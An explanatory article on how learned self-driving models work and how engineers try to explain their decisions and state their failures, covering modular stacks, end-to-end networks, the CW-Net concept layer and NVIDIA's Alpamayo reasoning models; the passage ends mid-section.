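# Explaining learned driving models and stating where, how and when they fail

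## How learned driving models work and why their failures are hard to state

A learned driving model is a neural network trained on driving data to do part or all of the work of driving a car. The network takes in numbers from the sensors, multiplies and adds them many times using stored numbers called weights, and outputs other numbers, such as a steering angle or a path for the next few seconds. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than written by hand. The procedure adjusts them little by little until the outputs come close to what human drivers did, or until they score well in a simulator.

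In 1989, a neural network called ALVINN steered a vehicle along real roads. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, reports that its inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 points, a laser range image of 8 by 32, and one value for the brightness of the road. These fed a middle layer of 29 units, followed by 46 output units that encoded how sharply to turn. If every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, the network has about 36,600 weights. Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model that the chip maker NVIDIA announced in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026), a sponsored report on an industry summit. The version for use in cars has about 2 billion.

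### One street, three designs

*Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) traces driving systems from modular stacks through end-to-end models to models that also handle language. The differences are easiest to see in a single scene. An automated car drives at 40 km/h down a street with vans parked along the kerb. A cyclist rides 25 metres ahead, close to the vans, and someone in one of them has just opened the door a hand's width. The cyclist will probably swing out to avoid it. A careful driver would hang back or pass with plenty of room. Suppose the car does neither and passes with 40 centimetres to spare, and an engineer opens the log to find out why.

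In a modular stack, separate programs each pass a readable result to the next. Kapse lists five: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Sensing provides camera images and lidar points (lidar measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects). Perception turns these into a list of objects, such as one cyclist 25 metres ahead moving at 15 km/h and six stationary vans. Prediction adds where each might go, such as an 85 per cent chance that the cyclist rides straight on and a 15 per cent chance that she moves left. Planning compares possible trajectories, which are paths with their timing, and picks one. Control converts the chosen trajectory into steering and braking.

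The engineer can therefore check each hand-over in turn. If the cyclist is missing from the list, perception failed. If she is on the list but her predicted chance of moving left was 1 per cent, prediction failed. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, name this traceability as the main advantage of the design. The drawback, they write, is that errors pass from one module to the next and accumulate, so a planner that receives a wrong list will make a plan that fits the list but not the actual street.

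Even in a modular stack, the log is readable only where one module passes its output to the next. The perception module is usually a neural network, so the steps between the pixels and the label "cyclist" are just numbers. Kapse notes that an object detector also typically passes on a box and a class label and drops the surrounding context. If the output format has no field for a slightly open door, the planner never receives that information, however clearly the camera captured it.

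An end-to-end model removes the hand-overs. Engineers train one network as a whole to turn sensor data into a trajectory or into control commands. In imitation learning they collect recorded scenes xᵢ together with the human driver's actions aᵢ, and the training procedure looks for weights θ that make the sum

Σ d( f(xᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

as small as possible, where f is the network's output and d measures how far that output lies from what the human did. In reinforcement learning the network controls a car, mostly in simulation, and the procedure shifts the weights towards whatever earns more reward, with points for progress and penalties for collisions. Neither recipe needs to mention cyclists or doors. If the network computes something about the cyclist, it does so because that lowered the sum or raised the reward.

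After the near miss, the engineer can read the camera images and the planned trajectory, which bent outwards half a second too late. To get from the images to the trajectory, the network computes thousands or millions of intermediate numbers at every instant. The cyclist may have had little effect on these numbers until she was close, or she may have had her full effect and the path was tight because the human drivers in the training data often pass that tightly. The log looks much the same in either case. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) states that models going straight from vision to action offer no principled way to inspect their internal reasoning. Partial tools exist, such as saliency maps, which mark the image regions that most influence the output.

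With this design, nobody has to foresee the door. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's AI work, gives similar examples in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. In one, the car has to judge whether avoiding a puddle is worth a moment on the wrong side of the road when nothing is coming the other way. Such judgements are hard to write down as rules, but a network can learn them from recordings of people making them.

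The two designs are less distinct than their names suggest. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training in which correction signals run back through the whole network, which may still have distinct parts. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) surveys a range of designs in between, some of which add readable side outputs to an end-to-end network. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one in commercial use. The first part of the network combines camera, lidar and radar data to produce a list of objects and embeddings, which are strings of learned numbers. A later part uses both to generate the trajectory. An engineer at Waymo can look up whether the cyclist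 was on the list, but the trajectory may not have depended on that entry, because the later part may have relied on the embeddings instead.

In its basic form, a vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a vision-language model, trained on images and text together, with an added part that outputs driving actions, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Many VLAs produce a scene description or a chain of reasoning before the control output, according to *BLUE* (2026). For the street with the vans, the model might write that there is a cyclist beside parked vehicles and a door is opening, so the car should slow down.

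The engineer can now read a sentence from the middle of the process, but it comes from the same kind of weights as the trajectory. If the log holds that sensible sentence and the car still went by at 40 centimetres, the sentence did not control the path. If the car did slow down, the sentence may have caused it to or may only have accompanied the slowing. Bellone, Sell and Soe say in *Glass-Box Automated Driving* that generated text describes the situation but offers nothing useful for debugging and can badly mislead about what the system did.

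Some designs also keep language out of fast decisions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control, so the company uses one to interpret unusual scenes and leaves instant reactions to other parts of the system. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead, and the vision-language model can contribute a signal to turn around even if the lane is free. The faster parts handle events such as a door opening beside a cyclist, and they produce no text.

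### What "inscrutable" means

The people who build these models can print out every weight and every intermediate result, but they don't know what the numbers mean. Training set the weights, and no designer assigned a particular weight to stand for, say, wet asphalt. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with older, symbolic AI, in which programs worked on defined symbols and a person could often follow the reasoning step by step.

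The newsletter Understanding AI compares how older and newer self-driving systems represent an object. In early software, a programmer decided what to record about a vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. Newer systems represent each object as a string of numbers and learn the format in training. Some of the numbers probably indicate whether the object is a fire truck or a tree trunk, and others may capture the position of a pedestrian's head and arms. The newsletter infers this from a 2024 Waymo research paper; the company has published little about the version in its cars. For a cyclist, the string could include a glance over the shoulder before she swings out. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told the newsletter that no list of variables is sufficient for good driving. If he is right, a system limited to object descriptions that people can fully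 read would drive worse.

### Three things people call an explanation

People who ask for an explanation of a driving model may want different things. Some want to understand what the network computes and what information it uses. An engineer who learns that a detector recognises bicycles mainly by their wheels understands part of this. Others want the reason for one decision, for example that the car kept its speed at 14:03 because the detector had classed the cyclist as a parked bicycle. Others want a forecast of where the model will fail, for instance with cyclists whose wheels are hidden behind large panniers.

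In this example, the forecast follows from the mechanism, as many explainability researchers hope it will. But a forecast does not require knowing the mechanism. Motor insurers forecast quite well which groups of drivers will crash without any theory of how individual drivers think, and a large enough test programme can do something similar for a car. Conversely, a true explanation of one near miss may be useless for predicting the next.

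The three also serve different people. Kuznietsov and colleagues list developers who look for faults, users who need to know how far to trust the car, and insurers and regulators who have to trace responsibility after an accident. Developers benefit most from knowing the mechanism, while accident investigators benefit most from knowing the reason for one decision. A regulator who must approve the car before any accident has happened needs the forecast. Many of the techniques that Atakishiyev and colleagues tabulate concern single outputs. They include saliency maps, counterfactual tests (which change the image slightly to see whether the output changes) and sentences about what the car is doing. Someone might build a forecast from a collection of such explanations, but the collection alone doesn't provide one.

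### Four questions about failure

The question of where, how and when a driving model fails combines four questions that need different evidence. The answers below are invented to show what a full reply about the cyclist would look like.

| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| In which conditions? | At dusk, when a cyclist rides beside parked vehicles and a door opens. |
| By what mechanism? | In low light the door affects the network's output only after the car has begun to pass. |
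| How often? | Once in 40,000 such encounters, with a stated margin of error. |
| With what warning? | An independent monitor flags unusual input one second before the path goes wrong. |

How often a driving model fails, under what conditions and by what mechanism are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others. A crash rate from millions of miles measures how often the system crashes, but may leave the conditions vague and the mechanism unknown. A laboratory finding about the mechanism does not show how many cyclists encounter the failure on real roads. The question about conditions also depends on the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and traffic the makers say they designed the system for.

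The mechanism matters because the same bad pass can have unrelated causes. Bellone and colleagues distinguish four sources of a wrong decision, and any of them could apply on the street with the vans. Rain on the lidar may have shifted the cyclist's measured position, which is a measurement error. The network may never have learned how a cyclist's speed and the gap to the vans combine, which is an approximation error. She may have been riding something absent from the training data. Or the company may have moved the car to a city where people cycle differently. Cleaning the sensor helps only with the measurement error. Bellone and colleagues argue that an engineer can hardly tell which problem to fix in a closed black box, and that the usual response is to keep adding data indefinitely.

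An account of a model's failures is complete only when it answers all four questions. A method that answers one of them well is still useful, as long as nobody presents it as answering the others.

### Who is watching the road

How much warning a car must give depends on whether a person is in charge of it. The engineering society SAE grades automation from Level 0, which has no automation, to Level 5, where the car needs no human in any traffic situation. Driver assistance goes up to Level 2, where the car may steer and brake, but the driver watches the road and must step in whenever something goes wrong. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe Level 3 as allowing the driver to do other things while the car stays inside its operational design domain, as long as the driver is ready to take over. Only Levels 4 and 5 are fully driverless, with nobody needing to be ready to take over.

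A takeover usually lasts a few seconds, according to Atakishiyev and colleagues. In the street with the vans, the car closes the gap to the cyclist in under four seconds. The system would have to request a takeover almost at once for the driver to act in time, so under driver assistance the safeguard is a person who is already watching the road. A driverless car has no such person, so it has to bring itself to a safe stop when its main functions fail.

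Having a human driver also changes what the records can show. When an attentive driver brakes for a cyclist, the log records an intervention, but nobody knows whether the model would have braked a moment later. Waymo similarly argues that improving a driver-assistance system does not lead to a driverless one, because human supervisors resolve situations that only unsupervised driving would reveal. The argument is plausible, though it also favors Waymo, which has driven the most miles without a driver.

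### Comparing with a recording, or letting the model drive

Much of the evidence about driving models comes from two easily confused types of test, both done off public roads. In open-loop evaluation, engineers feed the model recorded sensor data and compare its planned path with the one the human driver took. In closed-loop evaluation, the car follows the model's plan, in simulation or on a track, so its movement affects what the sensors pick up next.

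Suppose the human driver in the recording overtook the cyclist with 1.2 metres of room. An open-loop test that measures only distance from the recorded path gives the same score to a plan that passes 50 centimetres closer to her as to one that passes 50 centimetres further away. It gives a lower score to a plan to wait behind her, which may be the safest. Because the replay puts the car back on the human's path at every step, small errors never build up into large ones. Waymo compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the car.

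A closed-loop simulation removes these defects, but its results depend on the simulator. The simulated cyclist has to swing out when and how a real one would, and the simulated images have to affect the network as real ones do. Waymo (2026) now generates camera and lidar data for such tests with a model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, including events that almost no one could record in quantity, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. This lets a company test more conditions, but it does not by itself show how often any of them will occur.

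### Who uses which design in 2026

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as the companies that rely on end-to-end networks. Tesla sells the largest such system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), as driver assistance. It has nearly 1.5 million subscribers, according to PBS's *Earnings at Musk's Tesla fall as spending on research cuts into profit*, and a footnote in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that it requires active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Tesla also runs a small robotaxi service, and announced in its first-quarter report (2026) that unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston began in April. The Standard's *Tesla's once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reports that the service had covered 380,000 miles without a safety monitor in the car by July, while Waymo had driven more than 220 million autonomous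 miles by the end of March.

The British company Wayve has put its model into cars on Uber's network in London, with a safety driver still on board (Futurum Group, *Wayve and Uber Put British AI on London's Roads*). In September, Mercedes-Benz agreed to build Wayve's system into production cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars within 2 years*).

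Waymo uses the mixed design described above and adds a separate layer that checks each proposed trajectory before the car follows it. Its head of onboard software told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. According to Nikkei Business, NVIDIA's design runs a classical stack and a reasoning model side by side, and an arbitration layer chooses between their trajectories in real time. A writer at Understanding AI suspected that the end-to-end and mixed-design camps both exaggerate their differences. Wayve's own diagram of its single network includes a "safety expert sub-system", though the writer could find no details about it.

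### Four views

People who accept that learned driving models are hard to interpret disagree about what to do. Some want designers to build interpretable concepts into the model and make its decisions pass through them. Others want the model to output its reasons in words along with its path. A third group accepts a black box if its makers state the domain it works in, bound its behaviour and test it. A fourth wants independent checks that monitor the model and can override it.

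## The view that decisions should pass through concepts people can read

Supporters of explainability by design want driving models that have to calculate their choice of path from scores for concepts people can read, and from nothing else. Suppose the engineer investigating the near miss with the cyclist finds such scores next to the planned trajectory, with "close to another vehicle" at 61 per cent and "close to cyclist" at 4 per cent. If the network had to choose its path from these scores alone, she should be able to see from them how much the cyclist counted. Scores that a separate program worked out afterwards would be a guess about the network.

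Supporters of this view mainly argue that the alternative, explaining a model after it is built, is weak. Most explanation tools, including saliency maps, are post hoc, which means that engineers apply them to a finished model. The lecture slides of University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warn that such tools may fail to explain the model properly, adding their own errors to the model's, and that they often disagree with each other. If one saliency map marks the cyclist and another marks the kerb behind her, the engineer can't tell from the image which map is right. If the decision must pass through a quantity people can read, nobody has to reconstruct what happened. Engineers can also change a score by hand, run the last step again and see whether the car would have taken another path.

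### Cost maps, prototypes and concept layers

Engineers have tried passing decisions through different kinds of intermediate output. In 2019, researchers at Uber's self-driving division published a planner whose network outputs a cost map, which gives a number for how bad it would be for the car to be at each spot on the road ahead at each moment of the next few seconds. A simple procedure adds up the numbers along many possible trajectories and picks the one with the lowest total. On the street with the vans, an engineer could see that the strip of high numbers around the cyclist was too narrow, but not whether those numbers came from the cyclist, the door or the kerb, because the map doesn't record the reasons for them.

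Prototype networks choose an action by comparing the current scene with stored examples. The network turns the scene into a list of numbers, measures how close that list is to the lists for the example scenes, and gives most weight to the action that goes with the closest ones. The decision can then be explained by pointing to an example, as in "the car stopped because this scene resembles a recorded one in which stopping was right." The weakness is that two scenes with similar numbers may not seem similar to a person. Their numbers may be close because both scenes have a low sun.

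A concept layer has named units instead of stored scenes. In its usual form, the concept bottleneck model, one part of the network predicts the concepts and a simpler part computes the decision from them alone. If the concepts are good, even a weighted sum of them can perform well. A person can also correct a wrong concept and see how the decision changes. In a University of Virginia thesis, *Enhancing Interpretability in Autonomous Driving Models*, Peng added concept layers to a pretrained driving model and reported similar or better accuracy.

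The approach has a drawback in principle, since the decision can't depend on anything the concepts leave out. Waymo's Dolgov raises this objection to any fixed list of variables.

### How CW-Net works

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) avoids part of this difficulty by leaving a trained planner almost unchanged and inserting the concepts just before its last step. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, from MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional, described the method in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

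The planner they started from is part of a modular stack and receives the scene, s, as a list of objects that the perception module has found. A scene encoder H turns s into a string of numbers h, and a trajectory generator G proposes candidate trajectories τ₁ to τₖ. An encoder E then combines h with each candidate to produce another string of numbers, zᵢ, which represents driving that path in that scene. A final layer R turns each zᵢ into a reward, which is higher the more the path resembles what a human would have driven. The car follows the candidate with the highest reward. The team trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward under which the drivers' choices are the best ones.

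CW-Net removes R and puts two layers in its place. A concept classifier C turns zᵢ into a list of concept scores cᵢ, and a new reward layer R′ computes the reward from those scores:

cᵢ = C(zᵢ), rᵢ′ = R′(cᵢ), and the car follows the τᵢ with the largest rᵢ′.

H, G and E stay frozen, so training changes only the classifier C and the reward layer R′. The classifier learns from scenes with labels such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The reward layer learns to pick the trajectory that the original planner would have picked. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports a training set of 130 million labelled scenes for the classifier.

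An invented example shows why the concepts cause the choice. The car on the street with the vans chooses between two candidates, staying behind the cyclist or passing her with 40 centimetres to spare. R′ is a weighted sum of three concepts.

| | Close to cyclist | Close to another vehicle | Normal speed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in R′ | −3 | −1 | +2 | |
| Stay behind | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
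| Pass at 40 cm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −1.5 |

Staying behind earns −0.6 − 0.3 + 0.4 = −0.5, and passing earns −2.7 − 0.6 + 1.8 = −1.5, so the car stays behind. With the cyclist score set to zero in both rows and everything else unchanged, staying behind earns 0.1 and passing earns 1.2, so the car passes. This shows that the car stayed behind because of the cyclist score, without anyone having to infer it from a picture or a sentence. Only the three columns can influence the ranking, because R′ has no other input.

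The example also shows how easily someone could misread the display. Kenny and colleagues report that the screen in the test car showed the scores for the trajectory the planner had selected. Here that would be a cyclist score of 20 per cent, which looks unimportant. But the car chose that path because the cyclist score on the other path was 90 per cent. An engineer needs both rows to learn why the car chose one path over the other.

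### Driving scores and concept scores

Kenny and colleagues first tested the original planner in closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, a large benchmark built from recorded traffic. It was competitive with the top entries in the nuPlan competition, though slightly weak at pulling away from a stop. With CW-Net added, no driving metric changed by as much as 1 per cent.

This is evidence against the worry that making a planner readable must make it perform worse, at least for a planner of this kind. The result is less surprising because the team built R′ to match the original planner's choices, and it ranks candidates from the same generator. If most candidates in an ordinary scene are acceptable, a somewhat different ranking will barely lower the average score. The benchmark also can't show whether the two planners behave alike in the rare scenes where an explanation matters most.

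The classifier did much less well. The 2024 preprint reports a mean accuracy of 54 per cent on scenes kept out of training, with a precision of 23 per cent (the share of the classifier's detections that are right) and a recall of 77 per cent (the share of scenes with a given label that it finds). At these rates, if 100 scenes were labelled as having a stopped vehicle ahead, the classifier would flag 77 of them, along with about 258 scenes without that label. The figures are averages, so the classifier may do far better or worse on a particular concept, and some of the false detections could be scenes where the vehicle was there but the label was missing.

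These numbers come from the preprint, and the published version may differ. The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the validation results in the *Nature* supplement still show errors in concept classification.

### Three stops on a test course

The road tests took place on a closed course or a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel and an engineer and a researcher on board. Momchil Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and one of the paper's senior authors, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the planner was an earlier, experimental one with notable gaps, and that the team hoped CW-Net could help explain them. Kenny and colleagues describe three situations in which the scores led the driver to revise a wrong idea.

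In one of them, the car kept stopping shortly before a zone where passengers get in and out. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the screen showed a high score for "close to another vehicle", which pointed to some parked cars nearby. When the driver manually moved the car away from them and turned self-driving back on, the score fell and the car set off. This is decent evidence that the parked cars were the reason, though moving the car also changes its distance to everything else. It is weaker evidence for the causal claim, because the team ran this test with a variant of the network that computes the concept scores in parallel with the decision and does not feed them into the reward layer. In that variant, a score can change with the car's behaviour without influencing it.

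The traffic cone example supports this view better. The car reliably stopped beside a cone, and the driver blamed the cone. Just before each stop, the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, although there was no vehicle. When the team removed the cone and repeated the test, the car stopped in the same place, so the cone was not the cause. The curves of speed and concept score were also nearly the same. The distance between the curves with and without the cone was 1.12 for one measure and 1.6 for the other, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events. Across all the tests, spikes in this concept's score above 50 per cent also coincided with loss of speed.

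In the third situation, the team tested whether the car would stop for a cyclist, and it did every time, but the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver eventually noticed the low score and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input features for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit the rider. A rule-based backup overrode the planner and stopped the car.

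The cyclist test is the strongest argument for the method. Anyone who judged the planner by the car's behaviour would have passed it, but the near-zero score gave the driver a reason to doubt it without a collision or near miss. A large test programme that recorded only whether the car stopped would have taken much longer to reveal the fault, because the backup would have had to fail first.

The score gave people good reason to suspect a problem but did not reveal its cause. A score below 1 per cent could equally mean that the planner received no information about cyclists or that it received the information but the classifier had learned the concept badly. In their conclusion, Kenny and colleagues mention two further possibilities, that the training data held too few scenes with cyclists or that the loss function (the formula for the error that training reduces) did not work well for such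 a rare concept. People had to examine the planner's inputs to find the cause.

### A cause with a doubtful name

Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful. They argue that this holds even in the cone episode, where the road was empty, because the planner's false detection of a stopped vehicle caused it to stop. A faithful explanation has to match the model, even when the model is wrong about the world. This argument is sound but limited, since an explanation that exposes a model's mistake is more useful than one that hides it.

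The equations support only part of the claim, because they guarantee that the unit labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" affected the choice of path, but not that the unit represents stopped vehicles. In the table above, someone could rename the first column "wet road" and the car would still stay behind the cyclist, because R′ uses only the numbers. Whether the name is right depends on the classifier, and when a classifier has a precision of 23 per cent, fewer than one in four of its detections are correct.

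In the cone case, Kenny and colleagues conclude that the planner was hallucinating a stopped vehicle. Another reading is that the unit responds to several things that tend to come before braking, including stopped vehicles, and that something else at that spot set it off. Removing the cone rules it out as the cause but doesn't distinguish between these readings, since both predict that the car stops again in the same place. An engineer who believes in the hallucinated vehicle would look for faults in how the planner handles vehicles, which might be the wrong place to look.

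The names are also open to doubt because a concept score can carry information about something other than its concept, which researchers call concept leakage. Training only pushes the score to be high when the label applies and low when it doesn't, so the exact value can vary with other things. The cyclist score could be 0.62 when the road is dry and 0.68 when it is wet. A person would read both as "probably a cyclist", but with a weight of −3 the difference changes the reward by 0.18, which can be enough to change a close decision. The car would then be responding to the wet road through a unit labelled "cyclist". Training C and R′ together, as Kenny and colleagues did, can encourage this if the driving error also adjusts the weights in C.

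Some of it seems built into the design. Labels such as "approaching stopped vehicle" describe a type of scene, and all the candidate paths share one scene. If they also shared the same concept scores, they would all receive the same reward and the planner could not choose between them. The scores must therefore vary with the path, and only this variation affects the ranking. The unit probably measures something closer to "driving this path here would look like the recorded scenes with this label". That is still informative, but harder to read off a dashboard than "there is a cyclist".

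Leakage would also help to explain why the car drives almost as before even though the classifier is often wrong about the labels. Either the scores carry a good deal of information beyond what their names describe, or the choice among candidates matters little in most benchmark scenes. The published averages are compatible with both explanations.

Engineers can test for leakage by rounding every score to 0 or 1, which discards the decimals, and measuring how much worse the car drives. They can also overwrite the scores with the true labels. If the units mean what their names suggest, correct labels should not make the driving worse. If the driving does get worse, R′ was relying on something else. The tests with the parked cars and the cone changed the scene in front of the car. They were a useful check of the driver's theory about the scene, but they did not show what the units stand for.

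Even a perfectly clean concept layer would explain only the last step. It wouldn't show why a concept fired, because C draws on zᵢ, which is still unreadable. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can show that the car stopped because the scene matched a type from the training data, but not why the network made the match. They suggest combining concept types with prototypes, so that the engineer would see the label along with recorded scenes that resemble the current one. For the cone, such scenes might have shown what the spot had in common with real stopped vehicles.

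The layer also does not affect which candidate paths the generator proposes. If the car brakes in all of them, it will brake whatever the concepts are.

Because the concepts are added so late, everything before C keeps its rich strings of numbers, so the driving hardly suffers but that part of the network stays opaque. Moving the concept layer closer to the sensors would make more of the decision readable. It would also discard more of what the concepts can't express, which would strengthen Dolgov's objection. Choosing where to put the layer is harder still in an end-to-end model. The planner in these tests received a list of objects and scored separate candidates, so there was an obvious place for the layer. A network that outputs one path directly from camera images has no scoring step to replace. Kenny and colleagues maintain that the approach can be applied to any pretrained network,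 but according to The Rundown, their project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios and with one type of planner.

The method is still useful to developers. An engineer can search the logs for every moment when "approaching stopped vehicle" rose above 50 per cent and lidar found nothing ahead. This produces a list of places and conditions to investigate, without needing a crash. Kenny and colleagues make the related point that the concepts show which parts of the training data influence the car's behaviour at each moment. A list like this helps identify the conditions in which the model fails, but it gives little information about how often the model fails, and it explains how only through a concept label that may be wrong.

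### Whether explanations help people anticipate failures

Kenny and colleagues claim in the title of their CW-Net paper that the explanations improve a driver's mental model, meaning the driver's idea of how the car works and what it will do next. To test this on more than a single safety driver, they ran an online study with 120 participants, who each saw a re-creation of the three road situations. One group received CW-Net's explanation, and the control group received a generic one that took similar mental effort. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken theory, for instance that the car had stopped because of the cone. Average agreement was 3.37 with the CW-Net explanation and 5.46 with the generic one. The difference is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind.

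This is also roughly what one would expect, since the participants in the CW-Net group had just read a different reason for the stop and became less sure of the old one, while the control group had received no evidence against it. The team had also selected the three situations because the explanations had helped there. A harder test would include situations in which the concept was wrong and the driver's hunch was right, and would count how many people the explanation misled. Such situations should be easy to find because the classifier is so imprecise.

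The most important limitation is that nobody in the study had to brake, so agreement with a theory doesn't show that a person would act in time. The Rundown describes further studies in the *Nature* version that come closer to testing this. One had nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts predict what the vehicle would do. Another compared concept explanations with information on speed and steering, and analysed 99 people after attention checks. Both found that the explanations improved prediction, and in the study of 99 people this included surprising events. The public-road recordings for that study came from a car driven by a person, so they contain real traffic but no failures of the planner while it was in control. The Rundown points out that CW-Net has not been shown to reduce crashes.

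In the car, the safety driver gradually became aware of the low cyclist score over repeated runs at the same kind of target, and adjusted his speed for the next run. A test engineer can learn about a system this way, but a commuter using driver assistance meets the cyclist beside the vans only once. He has less than four seconds to look away from the road, find the right percentage, notice that it is too low and work out what follows. According to The Rundown, the project page acknowledges that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a production interface would have to avoid distracting them.

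Much of the other research on explanations in automated cars measures trust. Displays that show more information or give the reason for a manoeuvre tend to raise trust, and explanations given before the manoeuvre raise it more than those given after. But trust is a poor measure of whether drivers can anticipate failures, because a driver can come to trust a car more without getting better at telling when it will fail, and is then worse off than before.

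An experiment with 340 online participants tested explanations at three levels: what the car had perceived, what this meant, and what would happen next. People trusted the car most when they learned what the objects meant for it, but they also found that level more demanding. A study with 16 users tested different display elements and found that detected objects and their predicted movements were the most helpful for understanding a situation. A modular stack already outputs both, so drivers may get some of the benefit of explanation without a concept layer.

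In the experiment closest to the example of the street with the vans, 48 people in a driving simulator faced silent failures, in which the automation goes wrong without asking the driver to take over. An augmented-reality display on the windscreen showed them information about the situation. The displays improved takeovers, and the analysis suggests that the drivers' awareness of the situation played an important part. So a display can help people intervene in time, at least in a simulator. The result may not carry over to CW-Net, because an overlay on the road ahead demands less of a driver than a column of percentages on a separate screen.

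All this assumes that the explanations are right. In another set of simulated drives, researchers showed participants explanations at three levels of accuracy: correct about what the car was doing and why, correct about what it was doing but wrong about why, and wrong about both. The errors made people less comfortable relying on the car, more inclined to want control and less satisfied with the explanations. They also lowered people's opinion of the car's driving, although the car had driven in exactly the same way.

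With an explanation added from outside, that last reaction may be a mistake, because a good driving model can have a faulty explainer. It is more reasonable with a concept layer. The planner uses the concept scores to choose its path, so a plainly wrong score is a sign that something in the planner may be wrong too. Frequent false detections weaken this advantage. If "approaching stopped vehicle" appears several times a day on an empty road and the car mostly drives on without incident, people will either distrust a planner that is doing well or learn to ignore the display, even when it matters.

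Passengers are in a different position because they can't take over. Researchers put people in an immersive simulator of an automated car whose perception made mistakes, such as taking a van for a bus. Specific explanations revealed these mistakes and made the passengers more anxious, while vaguer explanations concealed them. Developers want the information that unsettled the passengers. So it makes little sense to look for one display that serves everybody, and the case for showing raw concept scores is much stronger in a test car than in a taxi.

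A false explanation that sounds right may be more dangerous than one that people recognise as false. If a display showed "close to cyclist" at 90 per cent because of leakage or a lucky guess, while the planner's path still ran too close to the cyclist, it would give an attentive driver a reason to relax. This harm wouldn't lower comfort ratings, because the drivers it affects feel more comfortable. To measure it, researchers would have to put drivers at the controls, show some of them a reassuring but false score, and record how many seconds later they brake than the others.

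## The view that the model can explain its driving in words

A concept layer with no unit for opening doors could not show the engineer whether the van door mattered in the near miss. Ordinary language has words for doors and nearly everything else, so some developers want a vision-language-action model (VLA) to produce a written reason together with the path.

The case for having a model explain its driving in words is strongest in rare situations. A network that imitates recorded driving learns little from events that hardly occur in the recordings. A vision-language model has also learned from text and images unrelated to driving, and may have learned from them that an opening van door means someone is about to step out. If it reasons about the scene in words before choosing a path, some of that knowledge may affect how it steers. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on its own vision-language-action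 model, argues that written reasoning could also feed safety checks while the car drives, and that it lets training reward the reasoning as well as the path.

Text is also easy to work with. An engineer can search a year of logs for the word "door", ask the model a question about a scene, or correct a wrong reason and train on the corrected version. NVIDIA tells developers that the text helps them tell whether a failure began in perception, in reasoning or in the choice of action. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* says that a car that can justify a swerve is easier to certify, audit and defend, and calls the idea as much a regulatory strategy as a technical one. These benefits are large if the text accurately describes what happened inside the network.

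Driving models that produce explanations existed before Alpamayo. Wayve presented LINGO-1, which commented on driving but didn't control a car, in 2023, and LINGO-2, which also controlled the car, in 2024. Waymo's EMMA, also from 2024, was a large multimodal language model that interpreted the scene and wrote the car's planned path as text. Waymo has since kept its vision-language model out of fast control. Developers still compare models on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving scenes from Wayve's work. NVIDIA's Alpamayo line is the best documented of the current designs.

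### From video to words to a path

In the experiments in *Alpamayo-R1*, the model receives two seconds of video from two front cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, and a record of the car's recent motion. A vision encoder cuts each image into patches and turns them into tokens, the strings of numbers that a language model processes. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason takes in the whole sequence and writes its reason one token at a time, so each word depends on the images and on the words before it.

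A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the trajectory by flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion methods that generate images. It starts with random numbers for the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path, one pair for each of the next 64 tenths of a second. It then corrects them in a few steps:

a ← a + δ · v(a, o, R)

Here a is the list of 64 pairs, o is the video and motion input, R is the written reason, v is the correction the network computes and δ is the step size. In training, NVIDIA mixes a human driver's real controls with random noise, and the network learns the direction from the noise back to the real controls. A simple formula for vehicle motion converts the finished list into positions. Because the process starts from random numbers, it can produce several paths for the same scene.

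On a workstation graphics card, all this takes 99 milliseconds, 70 of which are spent writing a reason of about 40 tokens. A car at 40 km/h travels just under 80 centimetres in those 70 milliseconds.

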